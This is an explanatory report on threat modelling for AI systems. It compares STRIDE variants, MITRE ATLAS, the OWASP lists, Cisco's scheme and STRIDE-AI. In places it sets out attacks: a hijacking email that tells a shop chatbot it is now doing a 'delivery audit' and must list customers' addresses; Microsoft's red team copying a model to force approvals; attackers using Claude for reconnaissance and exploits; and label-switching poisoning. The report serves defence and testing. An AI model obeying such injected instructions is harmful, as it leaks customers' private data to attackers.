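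A developer can start on this the same day. Replacing the vague version with a written-out route also moved the safeguard from the chatbot, where the shop has no complete fix, to the refund service. The refund service is ordinary software that never reads the email, so it can refuse the payment even when the injection succeeds. A full entry in the risk register would add a rating, an owner and a review date.

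It is less certain how much the diagram itself helps when a team rechecks its threats. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) describes a controlled experiment with practitioners to test whether analysts judge threats better with some material, such as advice from a language model, than with none, and whether adding a data flow diagram improves their judgement further. The paper is a registered report, which sets out the design before the main data collection, so it does not answer these questions. Until there are results, a team has good reason to make its diagram accurate but less reason to spend a day making it complete.

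### Why ranking matters

The public list of software flaws is growing faster than anyone can work through it. Between January and mid-November 2026, the bodies that number these flaws recorded more than 100,000, over twice the total for 2025, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*. The figure comes from the security company VulnCheck, which says that researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI. But attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, and that share has stayed stable, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *100.000 CVEs*. A company that fixed flaws in random order would fix about 70 for every one that attackers exploit.

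Severity scores alone are not enough to rank flaws, because a severe flaw may be in a program that no attacker can reach. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends ranking by evidence of exploitation, how exposed the affected asset is and the impact on the business.

The 1.4% figure is less exact than it looks. VulnCheck counted 422 exploited flaws among more than 40,000 new ones in 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025*. Google counted 127 that year (Greig, 2026, *Google*), and its count had already reached 141 by the end of August 2026. The two organisations evidently count different things, and neither can include attacks that nobody noticed. By either count, attackers exploit a very small share of the listed flaws.

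A threat in the shop's own design comes with no such record of attacks, so the team has to judge the likelihood itself, in words or with a numerical estimate. It also has to decide when to do so. With STRIDE, a team usually ranks its threats at the end, which means that it spends time on some it will later discard. With eSTRIDE, it sets priorities first:

1. The team marks on the diagram what each asset needs (confidentiality, integrity or availability) and rates each need high, medium or low.
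2. It follows each important asset from its source to its destination.
3. Along that path, it looks only for types of threat that endanger a highly rated need, and skips places where it assumes a safeguard already works.

In a simplified example based on the vehicle software, only integrity has a high rating, because a tampered-with update could be dangerous while a leaked one would matter little. The team can then skip information disclosure and denial of service, but it can't so easily skip spoofing and elevation of privilege, which may endanger integrity as well as confidentiality and availability.

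*Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems* (Tuma, 2021) adds a second, smaller company to the comparison, one that developed and tested self-driving technology. Its staff had a good knowledge of their system, a simulator for testing driving components, but little background in security.

| | Vehicle maker, STRIDE | Vehicle maker, eSTRIDE | Self-driving company, STRIDE | Self-driving company, eSTRIDE |
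|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | 7 h | 5 h 45 min |
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| Of these, high priority | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

Both methods produced correct threats at about the same rate, but the eSTRIDE teams found at least twice as many important ones. This is encouraging, but there were only four teams, one per method at each company, so nobody can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people. The eSTRIDE team at the vehicle maker also had an extra member and took a third longer. Tuma, who had developed eSTRIDE, assessed the results and consulted the companies' experts on doubtful cases. Still, the eSTRIDE team also found more important threats at the second company, where it had no extra member and finished sooner.

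Teams that rank first can miss threats. At the vehicle maker, the STRIDE team found six threats that the eSTRIDE team did not, all of medium or low priority. Missing these is acceptable if the early ratings are right. But if the shop thinks only about refunds and rates the confidentiality of customers' addresses as low, it will rule out information disclosure before anyone has looked for it.

Rankings also depend on the criterion people use. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what AI security work was most important and what was most cost-effective. A shared hub of security resources came first for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance. A risk management framework for AI agents made both lists, at fourth and tenth. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit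 from its recommendations, but the general point also applies to a shop, where the biggest threat may not be the best place to spend the next £1,000.

### How much an analysis misses

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Riccardo Scandariato and two colleagues at KU Leuven measured the gaps in STRIDE by observing 57 final-year master's students in computer science over three years. In the first two years, ten teams analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers. In the third, four teams analysed a version to which they had added login and access safeguards, and they drew much larger diagrams. Security experts decided which threats in STRIDE's published checklists applied to the system, then counted what each team had found, missed and got wrong.

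| Average per team | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 25.1 | 73.75 |
| Correct threats per hour, excluding write-up | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |
| Share of applicable threats that the team found | 36% | 31% |

Most of the threats the students identified were correct, but they missed about two-thirds of those they should have found. They rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and conversations at their final exams showed that they had little idea how much they had missed. The gaps were largest for denial of service, where teams missed almost three threats for every one they found. Scandariato and colleagues saw no particular threat that everyone missed, and they suspect that the length of the checklists overwhelmed the students.

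Experienced analysts might do better than these students, although the students had more training than was usual at Microsoft, where most practitioners reportedly had two hours at most. The true share of missed threats could be higher than the table shows, because the experts took their answer key from STRIDE's own checklists. A threat that STRIDE doesn't cover, such as the altered X-ray, would not have counted as missed.

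A team can list the threats it chose to set aside, though not those it failed to think of. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, examined 640 written assumptions in 96 threat models of a single system. Analysts used assumptions for many purposes, most often to exclude threats from further analysis. This is a sensible way to save time if the team writes the assumptions down. For example, if the shop assumes that its model provider protects its data, it removes a whole group of threats from its list. If nobody records that assumption, nobody will reconsider it when the shop changes provider. At the vehicle maker, the STRIDE team agreed on several assumptions without recording them.

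### Whether another team would agree

Three of the student teams analysed the part of the newspaper system that readers and advertisers use, and found 15, 38 and 53 correct threats respectively. A manager who received only the first team's report could not have known that the third team had found more than three times as many.

At both companies in Tuma's study, the two teams found mostly different threats. The vehicle maker's teams found 19 correct threats in total, with six in common. The self-driving company's teams found 58, with 14 in common. Some disagreement is natural because the teams used different methods, one of which deliberately skips minor threats. But the self-driving company's teams also disagreed about the most important threats, with only four of their 17 high-priority threats in common.

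Picking a better method may not solve this, because the research offers little guidance on which method is better. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated an experiment that compared analysing a diagram element by element with analysing it interaction by interaction, because earlier results were inconclusive on some measures of performance and gave practitioners little basis for choosing.

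One response is to have two people list threats separately for an hour and then compare their lists. Student teams that spent more hours did not find more correct threats, which is some reason to prefer this to a longer meeting. The evidence is weak, because there were only ten teams and nobody in the study tested the two-person arrangement. But it takes only two hours of the shop's staff time, and a large difference between the lists would suggest that both people have missed a lot.

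### Cost and upkeep

Full coverage takes a lot of time. If the student teams had listed every threat at every element of their diagrams, they would have had 214 on average. At the measured pace, one analyst would need up to seven working days for the smallest diagram and 26 for the largest. In the first two years, the students also took as long to write threats up as to find them.

Few software teams have that much time. Many now work in an "agile" way, building in short cycles and changing the design as they go, so an analysis may be out of date within weeks. Cruzes, Jaatun and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges and Experiences with Applying Microsoft Threat Modeling in Agile Development Projects*, followed five such projects at one company and identified 21 challenges to using STRIDE. Bernsmed, Cruzes and colleagues (2021) extended the work in *Adopting threat modelling in agile software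 development projects*. They observed five teams in one organisation, interviewed eight people from four organisations, surveyed 45 students at two universities and interviewed seven teams in a single organisation. They, too, describe threat modelling as challenging for agile teams. Such studies can reveal the variety of obstacles, but they can't show how many hours a typical team would tolerate.

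*Agile Threat Modelling*, a guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that when the firm's consultants tried exhaustive threat modelling on agile projects, the usual feedback included "Too long" and "We never finished!" The guide recommends holding short, time-limited sessions often, each covering a different part of the system. This regularly gives the team a recent threat model, though never a complete one. The team adds the most valuable security work it finds straight to its task list.

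Using a framework also takes expertise, but the evidence on this is more encouraging for small organisations. The novices at the self-driving company found correct threats faster than the experts at the vehicle maker, although roughly a quarter of the threats the novices reported were wrong. The speeds aren't strictly comparable because the two groups analysed different systems. Tuma concludes that a company can manage with less security expertise if it accepts a faster but less precise analysis.

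A ranking needs updating even when the system stays the same, because attackers change what they do. The median time between the publication of a software flaw and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). A company that reviews its list of flaws every quarter can leave a new flaw unreviewed for about 90 days, which was soon enough for the typical exploited flaw in 2025 but could come too late in 2026.

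A threat list is much easier to update when each entry includes the part of the system the threat passes through. If the shop raises the refund limit, someone can search the list for "refund service" and reread perhaps five entries. If the entries were as vague as "attackers could manipulate the AI", the team would have to start again.

### Choosing what to give up

Each way of saving effort leaves a different gap in the analysis. The students used a shortcut that STRIDE's documentation recommends, called reduction, in which a threat described for one element counts for all similar elements. This saves a lot of writing, but it can miss threats when elements look similar but aren't. For example, the shop's chatbot receives text from both the order database and customers' emails, and the two arrows look the same on a diagram, so a team could wrongly treat them as one. Ranking assets first leaves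 gaps where the team misjudged an asset, and working in short sessions leaves parts of the system unexamined until the team reaches them.

The last kind of gap is probably the easiest for a small organisation to accept because it is visible. The shop knows that it has covered refunds but not yet the mail archive. It should begin with the parts that can lose money or expose customers, and state in the document where it stopped.

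An organisation must also choose between a general framework and one fitted to a single deployment. Microsoft explains in its developer guidance that its product groups use different variants of threat modelling because adequate security for Windows differs from adequate security for a cloud AI service. It recommends threat modelling for any IT project, but accepts that a company may skip it for some applications after weighing cost against risk.

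Tailoring a method can save time. Scandariato and colleagues describe a technique from a practitioner named Dhillon, who added details such as programming languages to the system diagram and matched it against a library of 35 patterns known to cause trouble. Dhillon reported, from 30 industrial projects, that this found threats as effectively as STRIDE in less time, but gave only anecdotal support. Someone has to maintain such a library, and it only covers problems already seen. This is a serious limitation for AI agents because new attacks appear every few weeks.

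The shop can fit everything to its one chatbot, but a bank with two hundred models needs the same rating scale and form for all of them, so that its managers can compare a threat to the loan model with a threat to the customer assistant and fund work on the worse one. The team that runs each system should still describe the threats to it, because nobody at head office knows which service makes payments without checking them first.

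## Threat catalogues and how their entries become safeguards

A threat catalogue is a published list of attacks or weaknesses, each with a name, a description and usually some suggested safeguards. A team can check the entries against the diagram of its own system, so it doesn't have to think of every threat itself. A catalogue also gives everyone the same words for an attack that different papers may describe differently.

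In 2020, Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, targeted an internal model that allocated cloud computing resources. The team sent the model enough queries to build a working copy, looked for inputs that the copy handled badly, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. At the time, reports of such attacks were scattered across academic papers, company blogs and conference talks, each with its own vocabulary, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* The exercise now has a numbered entry in the ATLAS catalogue, and each step has a name that another company can look up.

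### How MITRE ATLAS works

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, built ATLAS with Microsoft and others. They modelled it on MITRE ATT&CK, an older catalogue of the methods that intruders use against ordinary computers and networks. MITRE (2026) draws ATT&CK's entries from real attacks and promotes it as a common language for defenders. Both catalogues have the same main parts:

- A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as getting in or stealing data.
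- A technique is a way of achieving it. Some techniques have sub-techniques, such as direct and indirect prompt injection.
- A case study lists the techniques used in one attack, in order. Practical DevSecOps, a training company, explains that ATLAS labels each case either "Incident", for a real attack, or "Exercise", for research or a red team's work.
- A mitigation is a safeguard, linked to the techniques it works against.

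ATLAS opened to the public in June 2021 with 16 tactics, 14 of which MITRE (2021) took from ATT&CK. An intruder who steals a password and moves through a company's network acts much the same way whether the target is a payroll system or a model. The other two tactics cover what ATT&CK lacked. AI Model Access covers the attacker's means of reaching the model, such as sending it queries or holding its internal parameters. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as building a copy of the model to practise on, as Microsoft's red team did.

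| ATLAS release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | about 70 | 57 |

The September 2025 figures come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025) and the May 2026 figures from CyberDefenders. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, also counts 35 mitigations. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so the current totals are probably higher. ATT&CK is still much larger. Its section on company networks had 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). That release added techniques involving AI, so the division between the two catalogues is becoming less clear.

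Many recent additions to ATLAS concern AI agents. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that one project contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than ten mitigations and more than 20 case studies, with an emphasis on agents and language models. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, helped write the agent techniques added in September 2025. In one of them, the attacker gets an agent to use its own tools, such as email, to send out private data. The first update of 2026 added a case study called SesameOp, in which intruders relayed commands to an infected machine through an AI company's ordinary programming interface.

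Anyone can propose an entry through the ATLAS website, and MITRE requires published research or a documented incident as evidence. In practice, large organisations have a strong influence. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 companies, including Microsoft, Siemens and five banks, for their part in the project. Problems at small organisations are less likely to reach the catalogue, partly because these organisations seldom have anyone to write them up.

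Since September 2025, each technique has also had a maturity level. "Feasible" means that it has worked in research, "demonstrated" that someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" that a real attacker has used it. A security manager who suspects that most published attacks are never used outside research can filter the catalogue by these levels to decide what to read first. The less mature techniques are still worth reading, since indirect prompt injection also began as a research demonstration.

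### The OWASP lists and NIST's taxonomy

Developers often want to know which weaknesses to avoid in their own software. For them, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes short ranked lists. The latest list for applications built on language models is dated 3 August 2026, as OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) confirms. SC Media gives its entries in order:

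1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (more tools, permissions or independence than the job requires)
4. Supply chain risks, such as a tampered model from a third party
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption (use of the model that runs up costs or makes it unavailable)
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure, such as revealing the system prompt
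9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the searchable store from which a model fetches documents)
10. Improper output handling (passing the model's output to other software without checking it)

Earlier editions of OWASP's GenAI LLM Top 10 relied on practitioners' judgement. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that for 2026 the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to sort. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* reports that the practitioners' vote still counted for about 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%.

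The two sources differed most on first place. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the list on incidents alone. OWASP argues that teams work hard to stop injection, so few successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the same argument could justify a high rank for any threat that experts fear and nobody reports. People may also record incidents by their results. If an injected email makes a chatbot leak addresses, the victim may know only about the leak. Under either explanation, prompt injection ranks first mainly because of expert opinion.

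OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative publishes a separate top ten for AI agents, with entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10. The list focuses on what can go wrong when a model uses tools and acts over several steps. Companies that sell AI security products contribute to the OWASP lists and sponsor the project, and they benefit when the listed threats look urgent.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is instead meant to settle what the terms mean. It sorts selected attacks from the research literature by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but doesn't rank them. Its terms are explicitly not exhaustive, as Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*. A company might use the taxonomy when writing a contract with a testing firm, so that both sides mean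 the same thing by "poisoning".

### One entry, from catalogue to test

Suppose the furniture shop's team reads about Agent Goal Hijack, the first entry in OWASP's list for agents. In this attack, someone changes an agent's goal, often through indirect prompt injection. The team has already dealt with one result, the false refund, but the entry gives them a reason to ask what else a hijacked chatbot could do.

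The diagram shows that the chatbot can look up orders and write replies, so a stranger could email the chatbot, claiming that it is now helping with a delivery audit and must list the last fifty orders with customers' names and addresses. The second half of this attack is the ATLAS technique of sending data out through an agent's tools. The team has now identified a route through the system, an asset (the addresses) and a loss.

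OWASP's advice on prompt injection is to assume that it will eventually work and to restrict what the model can do and where its output can go. On excessive agency, OWASP recommends cutting the number of tools, their functions and their permissions. The team turns this advice into rules for particular pieces of software:

- The order database returns only orders placed from the email address of the person who wrote in.
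- The mail reader supplies that address to the database directly. If the chatbot supplied it, a hijacked chatbot could ask for anyone's orders.
- The shop sends replies only to the address stored with the order, so a fraudster who forges a customer's address never receives the answer.

To test the rules, the team makes a copy of the system and fills its order database with invented customers, whose addresses appear nowhere else. It sends the chatbot a few dozen hijacking emails in different wordings and then searches the outgoing mail for any address other than the recipient's. It also checks the database log, which may show that the chatbot followed the attacker's instructions and requested fifty orders, but the database blocked the request. In that case, the injection succeeded but the safeguard worked. The team should also send ordinary questions about deliveries, because a database that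 returned nothing to anyone would also pass the first test.

Tools for such tests are beginning to appear. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that imitate prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot and let the tester swap in a different model, which would help the shop when its provider replaces the model it rents. OWASP offers a practice system called FinBot (OWASP GenAI Security Project, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM and GenAI*). OWASP's November 2026 guide, *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, covers safeguards and testing. In September, the GenAI Security Project took over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to enforce limits while an agent is running (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026).

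None of the shop's three rules is new to computer security. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, about 70% of ATLAS mitigations correspond to existing security measures. Vectra sells security products, so this figure is a rough guide at best, but it fits the example. The catalogue supplied the attack and a general principle, but the safeguard depends on where the database gets the sender's address, and that detail came from people who knew the system.

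### Mapping one catalogue to another

The attack in the shop's example appears in every catalogue, under several names and at different levels of detail.

| Catalogue | Where the attack appears |
|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Prompt injection, indirect sub-technique |
| OWASP list for language-model applications | Prompt injection |
| OWASP list for agents | Agent Goal Hijack |
| NIST taxonomy | Indirect prompt injection |
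| Cisco's framework | Goal Hijacking, with prompt injection as a technique |

A crosswalk is a table that links the entries of one scheme to those of another. The *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, which the OWASP GenAI Security Project published on 1 September 2026, links 51 weaknesses from four lists to safeguards in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, NIST's and ISO's standards and the EU AI Act. Checking every weakness against every framework would mean checking 1,275 pairs. A version from April listed 41 weaknesses from three lists, according to a copy of its documentation on pkgstats, so the project added ten in about five months.

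Some of this variety is unavoidable, because a law, an audit standard and a list of attacks have different readers. But the first four rows of the table describe nearly the same attack for nearly the same people, so the need for a crosswalk between them suggests duplicated effort. A bank that answers to several regulators and auditors can use the crosswalk to document a safeguard once and cite it under each framework, while the furniture shop can choose one OWASP list and ignore the rest.

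Mappings between frameworks can also be wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body whose AI framework has 243 objectives, says many organisations now use language models to produce these mappings in minutes. There is no authoritative mapping to check the result against, and errors can be hard to spot because the model gives a plausible reason for every link. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, which collects mappings to NIST's AI framework, warns that listing a mapping does not mean that NIST endorses it or that its coverage is complete.

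Mappings also go out of date when a catalogue changes. Excessive agency was sixth on OWASP's 2025 list (LLM06) but is third on the 2026 list, where unbounded consumption is now sixth. A spreadsheet entry that reads only "LLM06: covered" is therefore ambiguous, and should also give the edition and the name of the threat.

The bigger question is what "covered" means, which security teams have faced for years with ATT&CK. They often colour each technique green or red depending on whether they have a rule to detect it. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026) asks whether a rule labelled with a technique can reliably detect all the important ways an attacker might carry it out. Researchers at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense examined 144 detection rules for Windows and concluded that the labels alone did not show how deep or good the coverage was. They then looked at the behaviour of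 Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China. According to the summaries in the Center's *Blog Posts*, high coverage of techniques could again hide gaps in what the rules would catch.

These findings concern detection on Windows, and crosswalks for AI are too new to have a comparable record, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to do better. The shop can use a link between "prompt injection" and a clause about access rights to see where to look for a safeguard, but filling in the table changes nothing in the order database. According to its documentation, the April version of the crosswalk could score an organisation's coverage in 60 seconds, which is long enough to tick boxes but far too short to send a test email and read the logs.

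A company can make the mapping more useful by adding two columns, one naming the software that enforces each safeguard and one giving the date and result of its last test. A row with both columns blank shows only that the company intends to have the safeguard. The mapping takes longer to produce with these columns, but auditors can use it to verify safeguards and engineers can see what to fix.

### Cisco's combined scheme

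A single catalogue that covered every threat would remove much of the need for maps between catalogues. Cisco, which sells networking and security products, published a candidate in December 2025. In it, Chang and colleagues divide attacks into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques, and list 25 kinds of harmful content, from malware to unauthorised medical advice. Further lists cover the supply chain and the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

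Listing attacks and harmful content in one scheme helps testers, because attackers combine the two. A tester can try each jailbreak method with each kind of content and find, for example, that a method that fails for hate speech works for malware.

The case against the older catalogues is less convincing. Chang and colleagues rate ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy, the OWASP lists and the industry's other frameworks on seven dimensions. They give Cisco's own scheme full marks on all seven, and no other scheme full marks on more than one. One dimension, "unified integration", nearly describes what Cisco set out to make. Another is coverage of tools and multiple agents, where they give ATLAS a "No", although MITRE had added techniques for attacking agents through their tools that September. Cisco's customers may still find the scheme useful, but this comparison isn't a good reason to choose it.

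Cisco's scheme also has a problem common to any system that files each item in only one place. It assigns each technique to one objective, although Cisco acknowledges that many techniques serve several. Detection evasion, for instance, is listed under "supply chain compromise" but helps with nearly every other objective too, so a team that tested only the objectives it cared about could miss it. The first release also does not yet link every objective to safeguards, which leaves users to make the missing links themselves. Other catalogues remain in use, so a company that adopts Cisco's has one more set of names to map.

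### What catalogues leave out, and what shared names are for

The main limit of every catalogue is that its entries record what has happened somewhere, or what someone has shown to be possible, while an organisation needs to know what matters in its own system. OWASP ranks poisoning fifth and misinformation seventh. The shop trains no model, so it can do little about poisoning except choose its provider carefully, but it may lose a few customers every week if its chatbot invents delivery dates. Even a ranking that was accurate across thousands of incidents would put these two threats in the wrong order for the shop.

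Catalogues also miss some threats. ATLAS starts from an attacker, so it does not naturally cover the honest customer whose confusing email leads to a mistaken refund. No catalogue can list an attack that nobody has thought of, and a team may feel finished just because it has ticked off every entry. Looking for threats on the diagram first and then checking the catalogue for omissions is safer, and the AI versions of STRIDE use catalogues in roughly this way. Some methods for estimating likelihood also use ATT&CK's techniques as steps in a calculation.

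The strongest argument for catalogues is that shared names let teams exchange incident reports and tests. Thoughtworks (2026) recommends ATLAS for this reason, having found that teams without a common vocabulary overlook risks or treat them as a checkbox exercise. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE translated several incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, into ATLAS techniques and looked for the ones that attackers used repeatedly. This comparison requires every incident to be described in the same terms. A safeguard against a technique that recurs across incidents may stop several attacks at once.

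Labels depend on judgement, however, and people can apply them oddly. OWASP tagged eight incidents with entries from both of its lists in its round-up for the first quarter of 2026, according to Claw Times. In one, attackers used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits against Mexican government agencies, exposing about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. Defenders can also find what appears to be the same breach in ATT&CK, where MITRE added it in October. OWASP's tags for the incident include excessive agency, although the attackers were using Claude as a tool and the agencies had not deployed it. An agency would therefore learn little about its own chatbots from the case, and might not think to search that tag if it were worried about its tax database.

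## Extending STRIDE and asset-based methods to AI systems

A team can learn from a catalogue which attacks exist, but it still has to find where they could happen in its own system. STRIDE helps with that, but it doesn't lead analysts to mislabelled training data or the altered X-ray. Researchers have therefore adapted it for AI, and several of their versions start from a list of assets. These versions find some AI-specific threats but miss many others. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied three such methods to a small firm's system, and the best two covered only four of nine relevant types of threat.

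### From an asset to a threat with STRIDE-AI

STRIDE-AI, which Mauri and Damiani (2022) describe in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, starts with a model's life cycle, from data collection through training, tuning and deployment to maintenance. The team lists what each stage uses or produces, which helps them identify assets that are easy to forget. For example, developers use validation data, examples kept apart from the training data, to decide when to stop training. An attacker who changes a single validation example may be able to stop training too early.

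The team then asks how each asset could fail. For this it uses failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which began in the military and spread to aerospace, carmaking and other industries. A failure mode is a way in which something can fail, and an effect is the harm or waste that follows. The analysis has four steps:

1. The asset's owner lists its functions, including what it must not do.
2. The team notes which other assets each function depends on.
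3. The team looks for defects that could stop a function or cause one that nobody intended, and records the causes and effects.
4. A security analyst links each failure to a threat.

An asset can fail without an attacker. For example, raw data fails if the people who collected it chose examples that were too similar. The team records this failure alongside deliberate poisoning.

For the fourth step, Mauri and Damiani take the six security properties that STRIDE threats violate and redefine them for machine learning.

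| Property | Meaning for a model | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The output verifiably came from this model | Spoofing |
| Integrity | Unauthorised people cannot change or add to the information that the model uses or produces | Tampering |
| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced the output | Repudiation |
| Confidentiality | Using the model reveals only its input and output | Information disclosure |
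| Availability | The model gives useful outputs, clearly different from random noise | Denial of service |
| Authorisation | Only authorised people can send inputs and receive the outputs | Elevation of privilege |

The definition of availability is broader than usual. A model that answers instantly still counts as unavailable if it has learned nonsense from poisoned data, so the team records that kind of poisoning as denial of service.

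Confidentiality has an exact definition for training data. Let $f$ be the training data, $e$ any entry in it and $r$ a random entry. The developers could train one model on the real data and another on data in which $r$ replaces $e$:

$$f \xrightarrow{\text{train}} F, \qquad (f \setminus \{e\}) \cup \{r\} \xrightarrow{\text{train}} F'$$

The training data is confidential if someone who observes $F$ in use can infer no more about $e$ than someone who observes $F'$. If $e$ is a patient's record, confidentiality means that training on it reveals nothing extra about the patient to observers. A nearest-neighbour model, which classifies each new case by looking up the most similar training example, fails this test because the training data is part of the model.

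Mauri and Damiani also supply tables that link types of asset to properties and threats. Teams should check these tables before relying on them. The entry for raw data leaves out integrity, although it describes an attacker who secretly alters the data. The entry for a system's requirements lists denial of service as the only threat, which is an odd label for the legal problems that badly written requirements can cause.

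### The solar company's training data

Mauri and Damiani demonstrate the method on a European renewable energy company that uses a model to predict equipment failures at its solar plants. Sensors send readings to a data logger, a card at the plant that cryptographically signs them. The company's platform labels the readings and streams them to an outside platform, which trains the model.

One asset is this stream of labelled readings. Its function is to teach the model which readings precede a fault. It fails if someone deletes enough entries, adds enough false ones or switches enough labels, for instance by marking the readings before a breakdown as normal. Switching labels violates integrity, so the threat is tampering. The stream also needs authenticity because an attacker could pose as the company's platform or the model, which is spoofing.

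The analyst next draws a tree for each threat, showing what an attacker would need to do for it to succeed. The tree for tampering has two main branches, injecting false readings and switching the labels on real ones. The data logger's signature rules out false readings, because they would not carry it. But the signature does not protect against switched labels, because the company adds the labels after the logger has signed the readings. This is the most useful finding in the case, and it depends on knowing the order of those two steps.

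Mauri and Damiani rank the threats with DREAD, an older scheme that rates each threat from 1 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then averages the five ratings. Tampering with the training stream scores 4.4, spoofing it 4.0, and tampering with the trained model 5.2. All three count as medium risks, so the categories give little help to a manager who can afford only one safeguard. They accept that DREAD is subjective and use it only for a quick first assessment. Ratings also depend on the setting. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of attacks on language-model systems, rates an attack that wastes a model's capacity as more severe in a scenario where the attacker needs no special privileges.

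STRIDE-AI gives the least help with the last step, choosing safeguards. Mauri and Damiani concede that no method for finding threats is effective without guidance on choosing safeguards, and in 2022 they knew of no set of safeguards designed for machine learning. In the solar case, the company could sign each reading and its label together as soon as it adds the label, and the training platform could reject anything unsigned. That would stop an attacker who intercepts the stream, but not one who has broken into the labelling platform. Someone should therefore also compare a sample of the labels with the plants' repair records.

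### What ThreatFinderAI automates

An analyst using STRIDE-AI has to link assets to threats by hand. ThreatFinderAI, a free web tool by von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, does much of this automatically. It has seven steps:

1. The user describes the scenario and chooses the most important asset and the property it most needs, such as the confidentiality of customer data.
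2. The user draws the system in a diagram editor with 72 ready-made symbols for AI assets.
3. The tool extracts the assets from the diagram.
4. The tool looks up threats to those assets in a searchable knowledge base.
5. The user goes through the suggestions and keeps the relevant ones.
6. The tool looks up safeguards for those threats, and the user chooses among them.
7. The user estimates how often the remaining risks will cause a loss and how much each loss will cost.

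The knowledge base combines MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP AI Exchange and a report from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. It links each threat to the type of asset it affects and the stage at which it occurs, so adding a training data store to a diagram brings up poisoning as a threat. The researchers call this an attack graph, but it works more like an index. In security, an attack graph usually maps the steps by which an attacker could move through a system.

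They tried the tool at a law firm that wanted a language model to draft objection letters. The firm chose customer data as its main asset and confidentiality as the main property. The tool found ten assets in the diagram, four of them relevant to confidentiality, and suggested six threats to the customer data. The team dropped those that applied only to model development, then set aside a risk that the firm already had because its customer records were in the cloud. Two threats remained: customer data could leak through the prompt, and sensitive or copyrighted text could appear in a letter. The recommended safeguards were to remove names automatically before anything reached the model, log inputs and outputs, and have a person review each letter.

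This is an efficient way to get from a diagram to a short list, but focusing on one important asset can cause analysts to miss a route to it. The firm gave little attention to its case files because they came from an outside supplier and were not critical. But text from those files goes to the same language model as the customer data, so an attacker could use malicious instructions in a file to extract that data.

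The cost estimates need checking too. The firm's experts were 90% confident that it would lose customers over a leak at most five times in ten years, and that each loss would cost between 100,000 and 500,000 Swiss francs. Five losses at the top of that range would total 2.5 million francs. The tool's pessimistic estimate, which the true loss should exceed only one time in five, was about 2.67 million. The estimates for fines and legal disputes were also higher than expected from the experts' upper limits. A team that uses the seventh step should check the results with a rough multiplication before showing them to a manager.

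In a separate user test, seven people with no cybersecurity knowledge used the tool to analyse the design of a healthcare data platform. Four experts had already analysed the design by hand and found 44 threats. Four of the seven participants, including a pharmacist, identified all the relevant threats. The participants rated the tool's usability at 62 out of 100 on average, with scores from 45 to 85.

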